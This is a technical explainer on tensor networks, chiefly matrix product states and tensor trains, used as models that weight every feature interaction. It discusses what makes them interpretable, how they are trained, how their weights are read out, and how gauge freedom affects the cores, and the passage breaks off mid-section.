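# Tensor networks as interpretable models of feature interactions

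## Tensor networks, feature interactions and what "interpretable" means

A tensor network stores a very large array of numbers as a product of many small arrays. Physicists developed the technique to describe quantum systems of many particles, and numerical analysts developed it separately to compress data. Since 2016, researchers have also trained tensor networks as machine-learning models for tasks that would otherwise use a neural network. Such a model can hold a separate weight for every combination of its input features and still run on an ordinary computer. Some proponents also call these models transparent, because they can calculate exactly several quantities that they could usually only estimate for a neural network. How far they are right depends a good deal on what "transparent" means.

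### Why separate effects are not enough

Suppose two drugs are harmless alone but dangerous together. Let $x_1$ be 1 if a patient takes the first drug and 0 otherwise, let $x_2$ do the same for the second, and let the risk be 1 for a patient who takes both and 0 for everyone else. If we model the risk as a baseline plus a separate effect for each drug, the baseline must be zero because a patient who takes neither drug has no risk. Both effects must also be zero because neither drug does anything alone. The model then predicts no risk for a patient who takes both, whereas the product $x_1x_2$ gives the correct risk in all four cases.

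A product like this is an interaction, and its degree is the number of distinct features in it, so $x_1x_2$ has degree two and $x_1x_2x_3$ has degree three. A weighted sum of such products is a multilinear function, which is linear in each feature when the others stay fixed. If the features take only the values 0 and 1, every function of them can be written as such a sum in exactly one way.

The trouble is that $m$ features give $2^m$ products, since each feature is either in a product or out of it. This count includes the empty product, which serves as the constant. Even an image of 8 by 8 pixels has 64 features and therefore about $1.8 \times 10^{19}$ possible weights, which would fill about 74 exabytes at four bytes each. For MNIST, the standard collection of handwritten digits, with 784 pixels per image, *Tensor network for interpretable and efficient quantum-inspired machine learning*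 (Ran and Su, 2023) puts the count at about $10^{236}$.

The usual solution is to model only low-degree interactions. Among 64 pixels there are only 2,016 pairs and 41,664 triples. Generalised additive models fit one curve per feature, and an extension of them adds a surface for each chosen pair, which a person can still inspect on a page, but interactions of higher degree are lost. Tools that explain an unrestricted model after training have a related weakness, which *Beyond Additive Decompositions* (Liu and Hiabu, 2026) describes. A partial dependence plot, for example, shows how the average prediction changes with one feature while all the others vary. Suppose a drug raises the risk by ten points in patients who take a second drug and lowers it by ten in patients who do not, and that half of them take the second drug. The plot is then flat, although the first drug changes every patient's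 risk.

### Tensors, contraction and diagrams

With two drugs, the weights fit in a 2 × 2 table. The row shows whether $x_1$ is in the product, the column shows whether $x_2$ is, and only the bottom-right entry is nonzero. A third drug adds a third dimension to the table, and $m$ features need a table with $m$ indices. An array with any number of indices is called a tensor, so a vector is a tensor with one index and a matrix is a tensor with two. A table with 64 indices is too large to write out, so a tensor network represents it implicitly, as a rule for calculating any entry from a set of small tensors called cores.

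The operation that joins cores is contraction: multiply two tensors and sum over an index that they share. Matrix multiplication is the familiar case,

$$C_{ik} = \sum_j A_{ij}B_{jk},$$

where $j$ disappears and $i$ and $k$ survive. In the diagrams that Roger Penrose introduced in 1971, each tensor is a shape with one leg per index, and a line between two shapes means a sum over the index they share. The loose legs are the indices of the result. Taylor (2024), in *An introduction to graphical tensor notation for mechanistic interpretability*, gives the example of ten tensors with thirteen shared indices. As a formula it takes patience to see even what kind of object comes out. As a drawing it is a ladder without loose legs, so the answer must be a single number.

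Taylor also uses the ladder to show how the order of contraction affects the amount of computation. Contracting the whole top rail first produces a tensor with one leg for every rung, and its size grows exponentially with the length of the ladder. Working rung by rung never produces a tensor with more than three legs, and the amount of computation grows only in proportion to the length. Not every network has such a convenient order. Finding the best order is NP-hard in general, so no known method is sure to finish in polynomial time, and the contraction itself is #P-hard, which experts believe is harder still.

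### The main shapes

The commonest network is a chain. Physicists call it a matrix product state (MPS) and numerical analysts call it a tensor train. Every feature has one core, with one index for the feature itself and one for each neighbour in the chain:

$$W_{s_1 s_2 \cdots s_m} = \sum_{\alpha_1,\ldots,\alpha_{m-1}} A^{(1)}_{s_1\alpha_1}\, A^{(2)}_{\alpha_1 s_2\alpha_2} \cdots A^{(m)}_{\alpha_{m-1}s_m}$$

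The indices $s_i$ correspond to the features and stay free. The indices $\alpha_i$ are the bonds between neighbouring cores, and the sum runs over them. The size of a bond, usually written $\chi$, is the bond dimension. If each feature index takes $d$ values, a core in the middle of the chain holds $\chi \times d \times \chi$ numbers, so the whole chain holds about $md\chi^2$ instead of $d^m$.

Closing the chain into a loop gives a ring. A tree merges the features in groups, then merges the groups. A grid connects each core to its neighbours in two dimensions, which suits images. The CP (canonical polyadic) decomposition is simpler because it writes the tensor as a sum of $R$ terms, each a product of one vector per feature. The table below compares the storage for 64 features with $d = 2$ and with $R$ and every bond dimension set to 10.

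| Shape | Numbers to store | For 64 features | Exact contraction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full table | $d^m$ | $1.8 \times 10^{19}$ | Out of reach |
| Chain (MPS, tensor train) | about $md\chi^2$ | 12,800 | Cheap |
| Ring | $md\chi^2$ | 12,800 | Feasible, dearer than a chain |
| Tree | about $md\chi + m\chi^3$ | 65,000 | Cheap |
| Grid | up to $md\chi^4$ | 1,280,000 | #P-hard in general |
| CP | about $mdR$ | 1,280 | Cheap |

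CP is not necessarily the best choice just because it has the smallest count. A sum of ten products is a chain with bond dimension ten in which every matrix is diagonal, so the chain can represent everything the CP form can and much more. CP is also awkward to fit, because finding the smallest $R$ that reproduces a given tensor is NP-hard, and in practice people pick a value by hand.

### What the bond dimension limits

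If a chain is cut at one bond, the features on the left can label the rows of a matrix and those on the right its columns. The bond dimension at the cut must be at least the rank of that matrix. The two-drug table has a single nonzero entry, so its rank is one and a bond dimension of one is enough. The table for the sum $x_1 + x_2$ has rank two, so the pure interaction needs a smaller bond dimension than the two separate effects. The product of all 64 pixels, a term of degree 64, also fits in a chain with bond dimension one. The bond dimension therefore limits how much the two sides of a cut can depend on each other, but not how many features a term can multiply together.

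Any tensor can be turned into a chain by reshaping it into a matrix, splitting that matrix with a singular value decomposition (which writes it as a sum of simple patterns ordered by size), and repeating along the line. This alone does not save space, because in the worst case the middle bond for 64 binary features has size $2^{32}$, over four billion. Discarding the small singular values makes the bonds smaller, but Valverde, García Olaizola and colleagues (2026), in *Quantum-inspired tensor networks in machine learning models*, stress that the error grows with what is discarded, so strongly correlated data need large bonds. The order of the features also matters. Reading an 8 by 8 image row by row puts vertically adjacent pixels eight places apart, and every bond between them has to carry their relationship. For reasons like these, Wang, Pan and colleagues (2023), in *Tensor Networks Meet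 Neural Networks*, treat avoiding exponential size as conditional on the data, the network's shape and the bond dimensions.

### Origins

In physics the condition often holds. Describing the state of $m$ quantum particles takes exponentially many numbers, but in many systems of interest the entanglement between a region and its surroundings grows with the region's boundary rather than its volume. In a one-dimensional chain the boundary is two points, however long the region, so a modest bond dimension can be enough. Work on such states in the early 1990s, including Steven White's density matrix renormalisation group of 1992, made chains of tensors a standard tool for simulating quantum matter. Ivan Oseledets published the same construction for numerical mathematics in 2011 as the tensor train. The CP form dates from 1970.

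The first proposals to train a chain as a predictive model came in 2016. Miles Stoudenmire and David Schwab used one to classify images, with an optimisation method from physics. Alexander Novikov and colleagues developed a closely related model from numerical mathematics, explicitly aiming to give every feature interaction a weight. Both models rely on the hope that ordinary data resemble well-behaved quantum states, in that distant features are only weakly dependent on each other. There is still little evidence for this. Valverde and colleagues found that most tests of such classifiers use small datasets such as MNIST.

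### The claim of transparency

Ran and Su state the claim most directly, calling tensor networks a "white-box" tool and contrasting them with deep neural networks, which they describe as non-interpretable. They treat a trained chain as a quantum state, so that the squared overlap between that state and an encoded sample is the probability of the sample. The same chain also gives the probability of a single feature with all the others summed out, the probability of a missing feature given the rest, and an entropy that measures how strongly a feature is tied to the others. On this basis they expect "equal or better interpretability" than classical probabilistic models offer, though they add that many of the issues remain little explored.

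Wang and colleagues extend the list of readable quantities to mutual information between features, entanglement entropy, and Shapley interactions, which divide the credit for a prediction among groups of features. *SHAP Meets Tensor Networks* (Marzouk, Bassan and Katz, 2025) proves that exact Shapley values, the version for single features, can be computed for a chain in polynomial time, and much faster still with many processors in parallel. The same task is NP-hard for general neural networks. *Tensor Methods for Language Models* (2026), a survey, takes the more modest view that tensor theory is valuable for interpretability because it lets researchers describe what a model computes in a way that shows its structure.

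Ran and Su define interpretability as the degree to which a human can understand the cause of a decision, but they support their claim with quantities that a computer can calculate, which doesn't show that a human can understand the decision. The chains they cite for generating MNIST digits have about $10^8$ parameters, which corresponds to a bond dimension of roughly 250 with two values per pixel. That is too many parameters for a person to understand the model by reading them.

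### Three meanings of "interpretable"

In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, Lipton (2016) complained that papers call models interpretable without defining the term, and argued that it covers several distinct ideas. For tensor networks, it helps to distinguish three of them.

In one sense, a model is interpretable if someone can get exact answers to questions about it with a reasonable amount of computation. *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity* (Barceló, Monet and colleagues, 2020) defines one class of models as more interpretable than another, for a given question, if the question is provably easier to answer for that class under standard assumptions about complexity. The paper considers three questions: the fewest input changes that would flip a decision, the smallest set of feature values that guarantees it, and the number of ways to fill in missing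 features that lead to a "yes". All three are hard for neural networks, but which of the simpler models is more interpretable depends on the question. Finding the smallest guaranteeing set is easy for a linear classifier and NP-complete for a generalised decision tree, while counting is easy for the tree and #P-complete for the linear classifier. Questions about a model can therefore be hard to answer even when its logic is fully visible. *Explaining Decisions in ML Models* (2025) studies the same problem for trees, decision lists and forests.

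Chains do well by this standard on any question that reduces to a contraction. Computing the overlap of two chains takes on the order of $md\chi^3$ steps, or about 25 billion for the MNIST model, which takes a computer seconds. Grids do badly because contracting them exactly is #P-hard in general. Whether a tensor network is tractable therefore depends on its shape and on the question being asked.

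Lipton uses "decomposability" for a different property, that each input, parameter and calculation has its own intuitive explanation. A node in a decision tree, for example, might read "all patients with diastolic blood pressure over 150". He warned against trusting such explanations even in simple models. In a linear model of flu risk, the weight on vaccination can change sign depending on whether the model also includes age or immune deficiency. Interaction weights similarly depend on how the inputs are coded. If one codes "takes the drug" as $+1$ and "does not" as $-1$ instead of $0$, the product $x_1x_2$ becomes $\tfrac14(1 + z_1 + z_2 + z_1z_2)$. The function is the same, but each drug now has a separate effect. The entries of the cores are even harder to explain individually, because gauge freedom lets one alter neighbouring cores together without changing any prediction.

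Careful design can restore some meaning to the parts. Liu and Hiabu fit a model of CP type in which each term is a product of one curve per feature, so the partial dependence plot of a term for any feature is that feature's fitted curve times a constant. They also force every curve to be positive and get negative contributions by subtracting one product from another. If curves could be negative, a high value on one curve might push the prediction up or down, depending on the signs of the others.

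A model is simulatable, also Lipton's term, in the strict sense if a person can take the input and the parameters and step through every calculation in reasonable time. In a looser sense, the person only has to be able to work out what the model will predict. Simulatability depends more on a model's size than on its type. Lipton denied that linear models, rule lists or decision trees are inherently interpretable, since a large enough one can be harder to follow than a compact neural network. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) accordingly caps the depth of its decision trees to keep them simulatable. Even the small chain from the table, with 64 features and a bond dimension of ten, needs over six thousand multiplications for one prediction, which is too many to follow by hand. A person might still predict its behaviour from a good summary, such as a short list of its largest interactions.

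Experiments with people are needed to find out whether they can actually do that, since complexity results cannot settle it. Barceló and colleagues do not claim that their definition is the right notion of interpretability. Valverde and colleagues count interpretability among the provable advantages of tensor networks, but report that the field has no standard metrics or protocols for assessing it.

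## How a chain of small matrices stores every interaction

A chain of small matrices can store a weight for every combination of features because the product of the matrices expands into exponentially many terms. Novikov, Trofimov and Oseledets (2016), in *Exponential Machines*, used this fact to build a predictor intended for data such as text. In a review, for example, the words "not" and "like" together strongly suggest a complaint, although neither word is conclusive alone.

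### One weight per subset

With three features, the prediction of an exponential machine is

$$\hat y = W_{000} + W_{100}x_1 + W_{010}x_2 + W_{001}x_3 + W_{110}x_1x_2 + W_{101}x_1x_3 + W_{011}x_2x_3 + W_{111}x_1x_2x_3.$$

Each index of $W$ is 1 if the corresponding feature is in the product and 0 if it is not. To generate the products, the model uses a fixed feature map that turns each feature $x_k$ into the vector $[1, x_k]$. Multiplying together one entry from each vector gives one of the $2^m$ products, because choosing 1 leaves a feature out and choosing $x_k$ includes it.

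The weights themselves come from a chain. Each feature has a core made of two matrices, $A^{(k)}_0$ for when the feature is absent from a product and $A^{(k)}_1$ for when it is present, and a weight is the product of the $m$ matrices that its indices select. If we substitute this into the prediction and collect the terms feature by feature, the sum over all subsets becomes

$$\hat y = \left(A^{(1)}_0 + x_1A^{(1)}_1\right)\left(A^{(2)}_0 + x_2A^{(2)}_1\right)\cdots\left(A^{(m)}_0 + x_mA^{(m)}_1\right).$$

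The formula now has $m$ brackets instead of $2^m$ terms, just as $(a+b)(c+d)$ is a short way to write four products. The first bracket is a row and the last is a column, so a computer can multiply from left to right while keeping only one row of $\chi$ numbers, where $\chi$ is the bond dimension. A prediction therefore takes on the order of $m\chi^2$ steps. The largest weight tensor that Novikov and colleagues trained had 160 features and a bond dimension of 4. Its cores hold about 5,000 numbers, which determine $2^{160}$, or about $1.5 \times 10^{48}$, weights.

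### Reading the weights of a three-feature chain

Take the function $f = x_1 + 2x_1x_2 + 3x_1x_2x_3$. As a chain it is

$$f = \begin{bmatrix} x_1 \end{bmatrix}\begin{bmatrix} 1+2x_2 & 3x_2 \end{bmatrix}\begin{bmatrix} 1 \\ x_3 \end{bmatrix}.$$

The first two factors multiply to $[\,x_1 + 2x_1x_2,\ 3x_1x_2\,]$. Multiplying this row by the column adds its first entry to $x_3$ times its second. Each factor is linear in its own feature, so it splits into a constant part, $A_0$, and a slope, $A_1$.

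| Feature | Constant part | Slope |
|---|---|---|
| $x_1$ | $[0]$ | $[1]$ |
| $x_2$ | $[1,\ 0]$ | $[2,\ 3]$ |
| $x_3$ | column $(1,\ 0)$ | column $(0,\ 1)$ |

The weight of any product of features comes from multiplying together the slope for each feature in the product and the constant part for each feature outside it.

| Product | Calculation | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| constant | $0 \cdot [1, 0] \cdot (1, 0)$ | 0 |
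| $x_1$ | $1 \cdot [1, 0] \cdot (1, 0)$ | 1 |
| $x_2$ | $0 \cdot [2, 3] \cdot (1, 0)$ | 0 |
| $x_3$ | $0 \cdot [1, 0] \cdot (0, 1)$ | 0 |
| $x_1x_2$ | $1 \cdot [2, 3] \cdot (1, 0)$ | 2 |
| $x_1x_3$ | $1 \cdot [1, 0] \cdot (0, 1)$ | 0 |
| $x_2x_3$ | $0 \cdot [2, 3] \cdot (0, 1)$ | 0 |
| $x_1x_2x_3$ | $1 \cdot [2, 3] \cdot (0, 1)$ | 3 |

The readout is exact, and gauge freedom does not affect it. With so few features, the chain saves no storage, because its cores hold ten numbers and the full table holds eight.

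We can also take the slopes of only the first two factors and leave $x_3$ as a variable. This gives $[2, 3] \cdot (1, x_3) = 2 + 3x_3$, the mixed derivative of $f$ with respect to $x_1$ and $x_2$. Convy and Whaley (2022) use this quantity in *Interaction Decompositions for Tensor Network Regression* to show how such models go beyond linear regression. The interaction between $x_1$ and $x_2$ has strength 2 when $x_3$ is 0 and 5 when $x_3$ is 1, but the weight in the table is only the first of these values. A weight in an exponential machine always describes the joint effect of its features when all the others are zero. For two pixels, that means their joint effect in an otherwise blank image, which may be very unlike any image in the data.

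### Training without writing out the tensor

Novikov and colleagues minimise the prediction error plus a penalty on the sum of all $2^m$ squared weights. The penalty is practical to compute because contracting the chain with itself gives that sum exactly. As a baseline, they adjust the numbers in the cores by stochastic gradient descent, which repeatedly takes a small random batch of examples and moves those numbers in the direction that reduces the error.

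Their preferred method treats the weight tensor as a single object. A plain gradient step would add another chain to the tensor and increase its bond dimension, so after many steps the model would become too large. They therefore first project the gradient onto the directions in which the tensor can move, to first order, while its bond dimension stays fixed. They then take a step in the projected direction, which may temporarily increase the bond dimension, and compress the result back to the chosen size. Tensors with a fixed bond dimension form a curved surface known as a Riemannian manifold, so the method is called Riemannian optimisation. The projection takes little computation because the products formed from a single training example make a tensor of bond dimension one.

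This scheme restricts the choice of penalty. People who want a short list of relevant terms often penalise the absolute values of the weights instead of their squares, because that pushes many weights to exactly zero. For a chain, the gradient of such a penalty can have an arbitrarily large bond dimension, so the Riemannian method loses its advantage. The squared penalty shrinks the weights, but an exponential machine trained with it normally still has a nonzero weight for nearly every subset of features.

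Training also depends on the cores' initial values. It stalled completely on the dataset with 160 features when the cores began as random noise. Novikov and colleagues suggest that multiplying so many random factors makes the gradients vanish or explode, or that high-degree terms dominate at the start. Training worked when the cores were initialized to represent an ordinary linear model, which a chain of bond dimension two can do exactly. A linear model with random weights worked about as well as a fitted one.

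### What the experiments found

The clearest success was on artificial data. Novikov and colleagues generated 100,000 training examples with 30 features, each randomly $+1$ or $-1$, and made the target a sum of 20 randomly weighted products of six features. They scored models by the area under the ROC curve (AUC), the chance that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. Guessing gives 0.5. The closest competitor was the factorisation machine, which also assigns a weight to every interaction up to a chosen degree but stores the weights in CP form.

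| Model | Test AUC | Training time (seconds) |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.50 | 0.4 |
| Neural network | 0.50 | 47 |
| Random forest | 0.55 | 21 |
| Support vector machine, degree 6 | 0.56 | 4,091 |
| Factorisation machine, degree 6 | 0.57 | 549 |
| The same, trained longer | 0.86 | 6,039 |
| The same, trained longest | 0.96 | 38,918 |
| Exponential machine, $\chi = 3$ | 0.79 | 65 |
| Exponential machine, $\chi = 8$ | 0.85 | 1,831 |
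| Exponential machine, $\chi = 16$ | 0.96 | 48,879 |

The exponential machine did much better than the factorisation machine when running time was short, but both reached 0.96 after more than ten hours. The task also suited them unusually well. When features are independent and take the values $+1$ and $-1$, a product of six of them is uncorrelated with every product of fewer, so a method that looks for simple patterns first finds none. But a sum of 20 products always fits in a chain of bond dimension 20.

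The model had much less of an advantage on real data. On MovieLens 100K, a set of film ratings, the task was to predict whether a user had given a film the top rating. The exponential machine, which includes every interaction, reached an AUC of 0.784, compared with 0.782 for logistic regression, which includes none. Two implementations of degree-three factorisation machines reached 0.782 and 0.786. On the HIV dataset, which has 160 features, the Riemannian method reduced the training error about 20 times faster than the baseline, but the model overfitted because it had only 1,300 training examples for about 5,000 parameters. The experiment therefore shows that one can train a tensor with $2^{160}$ weights, but it gives little reason to trust the individual weights.

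Some weights would be meaningless even with unlimited data. Another of the datasets describes cars by six properties, three with four possible values and three with three. The standard encoding gives each value its own 0/1 feature, which makes 21 features and about 2.1 million products. A car has only one value for each property, so any product that combines two values of the same property is always zero. Only 8,000 products can be nonzero, and the other 99.6 per cent of the weights could take any value without changing a prediction. Novikov and colleagues saw this as wasted capacity and proposed one core per property, with an index that selects one of its values or none. The unused weights are also a problem for anyone reading the model, because the chain returns weights for impossible combinations as well as real ones.

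### The cosine-sine map

Stoudenmire and Schwab (2016), in *Supervised Learning With Quantum-Inspired Tensor Networks*, trained the same kind of chain with a feature map from physics. They turn a pixel whose value runs from 0 for white to 1 for black into

$$\left[\cos\left(\tfrac{\pi}{2}x\right),\ \sin\left(\tfrac{\pi}{2}x\right)\right],$$

a vector of length one that corresponds to the state of a single quantum bit. Their training method, adapted from White's density matrix renormalisation group, works on two neighbouring cores at a time. It merges them, improves the merged core by a gradient step, and splits it again with a singular value decomposition, discarding the small singular values. It then moves on to the next pair and sweeps back and forth along the chain. Each bond can therefore grow or shrink as needed, whereas Novikov and colleagues had to choose one size in advance.

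Stoudenmire and Schwab tested the classifier on MNIST digits, which they shrank to 14 by 14 pixels. It misclassified about 5 per cent of the 10,000 test images with bond dimensions of at most 10, about 2 per cent with at most 20, and 0.97 per cent with at most 120. Two or three sweeps were usually enough to train it.

The monograph *Tensor Networks for Dimensionality Reduction and Large-Scale Optimizations. Part 2* (2017) credits both groups with the exponential machine, but the entries of their weight tensors have different meanings. In the cosine-sine model, every term has a factor from every pixel, a cosine where the index selects white and a sine where it selects black, so no entry belongs to a subset of the pixels. Stoudenmire and Schwab point out that each entry is instead the model's output for one particular image of pure black and pure white pixels, because all the other terms vanish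 on that image.

For the three-feature function, $f(1,1,0) = 3$, so a cosine-sine chain that agrees with $f$ on inputs of 0s and 1s has 3 as the corresponding entry, although the weight of $x_1x_2$ is 2. To recover that weight, one has to subtract the outputs for the smaller subsets: $f(1,1,0) - f(1,0,0) - f(0,1,0) + f(0,0,0) = 3 - 1 - 0 + 0 = 2$. For black-and-white inputs, one can do this for the whole chain at once by keeping each core's matrix for white as the constant part and using the matrix for black minus the matrix for white as the slope. The bond dimension stays the same. On grey pixels, the converted chain gives different predictions because the original is not linear in each pixel's value. Convy and Whaley chose $[1, x]$ because every term is then a product of some of the original features, which makes the output easier to interpret.

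Stoudenmire and Schwab offered another interpretation, in which training selects a small set of relevant features. If the chain is cut at a bond, the cores on each side reduce the exponentially many input terms to at most $\chi$ combinations, and the model bases its decision on products of these. But with $\chi = 120$ there are up to 14,400 such products, and each combination can mix terms from every pixel on its side, so a person could not name the selected features. *A Tensor Network Framework for Interpretable Graph Analysis of Brain Networks* (2026) still uses a chain in this style. It encodes each feature as a quantum bit, compares the resulting classifier with XGBoost, a widely used method based on decision trees, and identifies the pairs of features that contribute most to the classification.

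### Bond dimension and degree

The bond dimension can be thought of as the number of values that the left part of the chain passes to the right part during a prediction, which is why it limits dependence and not degree. In the three-feature example, the first bond passes one number, $x_1$. The second passes two, $x_1 + 2x_1x_2$ and $3x_1x_2$, because $x_3$ multiplies only one of them.

Expanding the product $(1+x_1)(1+x_2)\cdots(1+x_m)$ gives every interaction of every degree, each with weight 1. Yet each factor is a single number, so the bond dimension is one, and the chain passes on only the product so far. For features that are 0 or 1, the function doubles with each feature that is present, and its logarithm is a sum of separate effects. A linear model, by contrast, needs a bond dimension of two, because its chain passes on both the total so far and a constant 1 that the later features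 multiply.

Sums of pairwise products show how much the order of the features can matter. Suppose $2k$ features form $k$ pairs and the function is the sum of the $k$ products. If partners are adjacent, the chain passes on at most three numbers at a time: a constant 1, the total of the finished pairs and, in the middle of a pair, the value of its first feature. If all the first partners come before all the second partners, no pair is complete at the middle of the chain, so the middle bond has to pass on $k$ separate numbers, one for each pair.

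| Function of 64 features | Highest degree | Nonzero weights | Largest bond |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product of all features | 64 | 1 | 1 |
| Product of all $(1+x_i)$ | 64 | $1.8 \times 10^{19}$ | 1 |
| Linear model | 1 | 64 | 2 |
| 32 pairs, partners adjacent | 2 | 32 | 3 |
| 32 pairs, partners in opposite halves | 2 | 32 | 32 |

The last two rows show the same function with its features in different orders. With each bond as small as possible, the cores hold 744 numbers in the good order and 47,744 in the bad one.

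The bond dimension of a trained model gives only an upper limit on the dependence that the model represents. In *Residual Matrix Product State for Machine Learning* (2020), Meng, Zhang and colleagues trained chains with bond dimensions of 20, 30 and 40 to classify images, set the smallest parameters to zero and retrained the rest. Chains with the same number of remaining parameters were about equally accurate, whatever their bond dimension. Meng and colleagues concluded that the number of parameters in use describes a model's capacity better than bond dimension does.

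### Choosing an order for the features

The features must be arranged in a line before training, and when the bond dimension is limited, their order affects which interactions the model can learn. Stoudenmire and Schwab ordered pixels along a zig-zag path that keeps neighbouring pixels as close together as possible on average. Tabular features often have no natural order. An interaction missing from a trained chain may therefore be absent from the data, or the bond dimension may have been too small to carry it between two distant positions.

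Alexander, De La Vega and colleagues (2023), in *What Makes Data Suitable for a Locally Connected Neural Network?*, analysed the problem for trees in which the same limit applies to every bond. To measure the dependence between two groups of features, they rearrange a tensor that describes the data into a matrix, as at a cut in a chain. They then scale the squared singular values to sum to one and take their entropy. They proved that a tree of moderate size can predict accurately if and only if this entropy is low for certain blocks of consecutive features. This suggests searching for an order of the features with low entropy, but an exact search would take too much computation. They used correlations instead of entropy, which turned the search into a series of standard graph-partitioning problems. The new orders substantially improved the accuracy of several common neural networks that process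 neighbouring inputs together.

Reordering a chain helps only if some order puts strongly dependent positions close together. *Scalable Preparation of Matrix Product States* (2026), a paper on loading data into quantum computers, uses reordering to move such positions closer. In one example using company data, the dependence was concentrated in a few distant pairs, and reordering lowered the method's cost function by 28 per cent. In another, every position in a cluster depended strongly on every other, and reordering helped little because the cluster looks the same in any order.

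### Reading one weight and finding the largest

Reading a weight takes about as much computation as making a prediction, since both multiply one matrix per feature. Meng and colleagues used a variant in which the constant part of every core is the identity matrix. The weight of $x_2x_5x_9$ then depends only on the slopes of those three features and the vectors at the ends of the chain. The variant has half as many parameters as an ordinary chain and was almost as accurate on Fashion-MNIST, a collection of small images of clothing.

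However, someone trying to understand a model usually doesn't know which of the $2^m$ weights to check. Checking all the pairs and triples of 64 features takes only 43,680 readings, but checking every subset would take about 585 years at a billion readings per second. Some totals can be computed without a search. Setting every feature to 1 gives the sum of all the weights, which is 6 in the three-feature example, and contracting the chain with itself gives the sum of their squares, which is 14. Neither total shows which weights are large.

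If the bond dimension is one, the largest weight is easy to find, because one can choose the larger of the constant part and the slope separately for each feature. For larger bond dimensions, Grasedyck, Juschka and Löbbert (2019), in *Finding entries of maximum absolute value in low-rank tensors*, call the problem "surprisingly difficult" and report that no comparable algorithm is known. Kliesch, Gross and Eisert (2014) had already given a good reason for this difficulty in *Matrix product operators and states*, where they proved that it is NP-hard to decide whether a certain kind of chain has an eigenvalue below a given threshold. The chains in their proof represent diagonal matrices, whose eigenvalues are their entries, so the proof covers the search for an extreme entry. The proof encodes a puzzle in which each domino carries a word on each half, and the task is to choose a sequence of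 dominoes so that the upper words and the lower words spell the same text. An entry of the chain falls below the threshold exactly when the corresponding sequence solves the puzzle.

A problem that is hard in the worst case can still be solved well on ordinary chains. *Optimization of Functions Given in the Tensor Train Format* (Chertkov, Ryzhakov and colleagues, 2022) describes a method that goes through the cores in order and keeps only the $K$ most promising partial choices at each step. It judges a partial choice by the sum of the squares of all the entries it could still lead to, which takes little computation to get from the chain. On random tensors with four to six indices, where every entry could be checked, the errors were no larger than rounding errors. On five test functions with 100 variables, the method found the known minimum, or came extremely close to it, in about 40 seconds.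 Those chains had bond dimensions of at most three, far smaller than those of an accurate image classifier.

The method can miss a single large weight when there are many moderate ones. Suppose the four weights without $x_1$ are all 2, while those with $x_1$ are 3.5, 0, 0 and 0. The sums of squares are 16 and 12.25, so with $K = 1$ the search discards $x_1$ and returns 2 instead of 3.5. Keeping two candidates solves this case, but Chertkov and colleagues proved that in the worst case the result can be exponentially smaller than the true maximum. Another approach looks for a small submatrix with a large determinant, which is likely to contain a large entry. *TTOpt* (2022) extends this approach to tensors but does not guarantee finding the optimum, and *Higher-Order vs. Quadratic Binary Optimization* (2026) still relies on that method.

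Compressing a chain to make the search easier can remove the weight the search is meant to find. Grasedyck and colleagues give a matrix example, shown here with convenient numbers. Suppose a matrix has a 100 by 100 block of entries equal to 0.01 and, in a row and column of its own, a single entry of 0.1. The best rank-one approximation has an overall error of only about 10 per cent, but it keeps the block and drops the single entry, which is ten times the size of any other. Both training methods of 2016 cut singular values in the same way to keep their bonds small, so a strong but isolated interaction can disappear before anyone reads the model.

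## What the individual factors leave undetermined

The weights of a chain are determined by the function it computes, but the numbers in its cores are not, because many different sets of cores give exactly the same function. Physicists call this redundancy gauge freedom, and it limits what can be learned by looking at one core.

### One function, many sets of cores

The three-feature function from the previous section was

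$$f = \begin{bmatrix} x_1 \end{bmatrix}\begin{bmatrix} 1+2x_2 & 3x_2 \end{bmatrix}\begin{bmatrix} 1 \\ x_3 \end{bmatrix}.$$

A matrix times its inverse is the identity, so we can insert such a pair between the last two cores without changing $f$. Take

$$X = \begin{bmatrix} 1 & 1 \\ 0 & 1 \end{bmatrix}, \qquad X^{-1} = \begin{bmatrix} 1 & -1 \\ 0 & 1 \end{bmatrix}.$$

Multiplying $X$ into the core on its left and $X^{-1}$ into the core on its right gives

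$$f = \begin{bmatrix} x_1 \end{bmatrix}\begin{bmatrix} 1+2x_2 & 1+5x_2 \end{bmatrix}\begin{bmatrix} 1-x_3 \\ x_3 \end{bmatrix}.$$

This still multiplies out to $x_1 + 2x_1x_2 + 3x_1x_2x_3$, but in the cores the 3 has become a 5, and $x_3$ appears with a minus sign although it never lowers the function when the features are 0 or 1. A different choice of $X$ can remove the 3 from the cores altogether. If the top right corner of $X$ is $-1.5$ instead of 1, the last two cores become $[1+2x_2,\ -1.5]$ and the column $(1+1.5x_3,\ x_3)$.

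If $x_3$ can only be 0 or 1, the first two versions both have a sensible interpretation. Leaving aside the common factor $x_1$, the bond in the original carries the function's value at $x_3 = 0$ and the coefficient of $x_3$, while the bond in the second version carries the function's values at $x_3 = 0$ and $x_3 = 1$. The function gives no reason to prefer one version over the other.

*A Practical Guide to the Numerical Implementation of Tensor Networks I* (Evenbly, 2022) explains that $X$ can be any invertible matrix, and that every bond has this freedom. For a bond of size ten, $X$ has 100 free entries, so about half of the roughly 12,800 numbers stored in the first section's 64-feature chain are redundant.

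A single entry of a core therefore has no meaning by itself, but predictions, interaction weights and probabilities do, because they come from the whole product. The singular values across a cut are also meaningful. For the cut before $x_3$ in the example, they are about 3.65 and 0.82 whichever cores we start from, and their squares add up to 14, the sum of the squared weights. Like the weights, the singular values depend on how the inputs are coded.

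### Canonical forms

The usual response is to agree on a standard choice of cores, called a canonical form. In the most common one, one core is chosen as the orthogonality centre, and every other core gives the identity when contracted with itself over all indices except the bond that leads towards the centre. One way to reach this form is to start at the end of the chain and split each core in turn by a QR decomposition, which writes a matrix as a matrix $Q$ with orthonormal columns times a triangular matrix $R$. $Q$ replaces the core, and the next core absorbs $R$.

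This form makes compression reliable. The squared entries of the centre have the same sum as those of the whole tensor, so dropping the centre's smallest singular values gives the best approximation of the whole tensor at that cut. Evenbly points out that without this form, the same truncation only minimises the error in one core.

It does not make the cores easier to read. If we apply the QR step to the example and make the last core the centre, the last two cores become, after rounding,

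$$\begin{bmatrix} 0.45+0.89x_2 & -0.89+0.45x_2 \end{bmatrix}\begin{bmatrix} 2.24+2.68x_3 \\ 1.34x_3 \end{bmatrix}.$$

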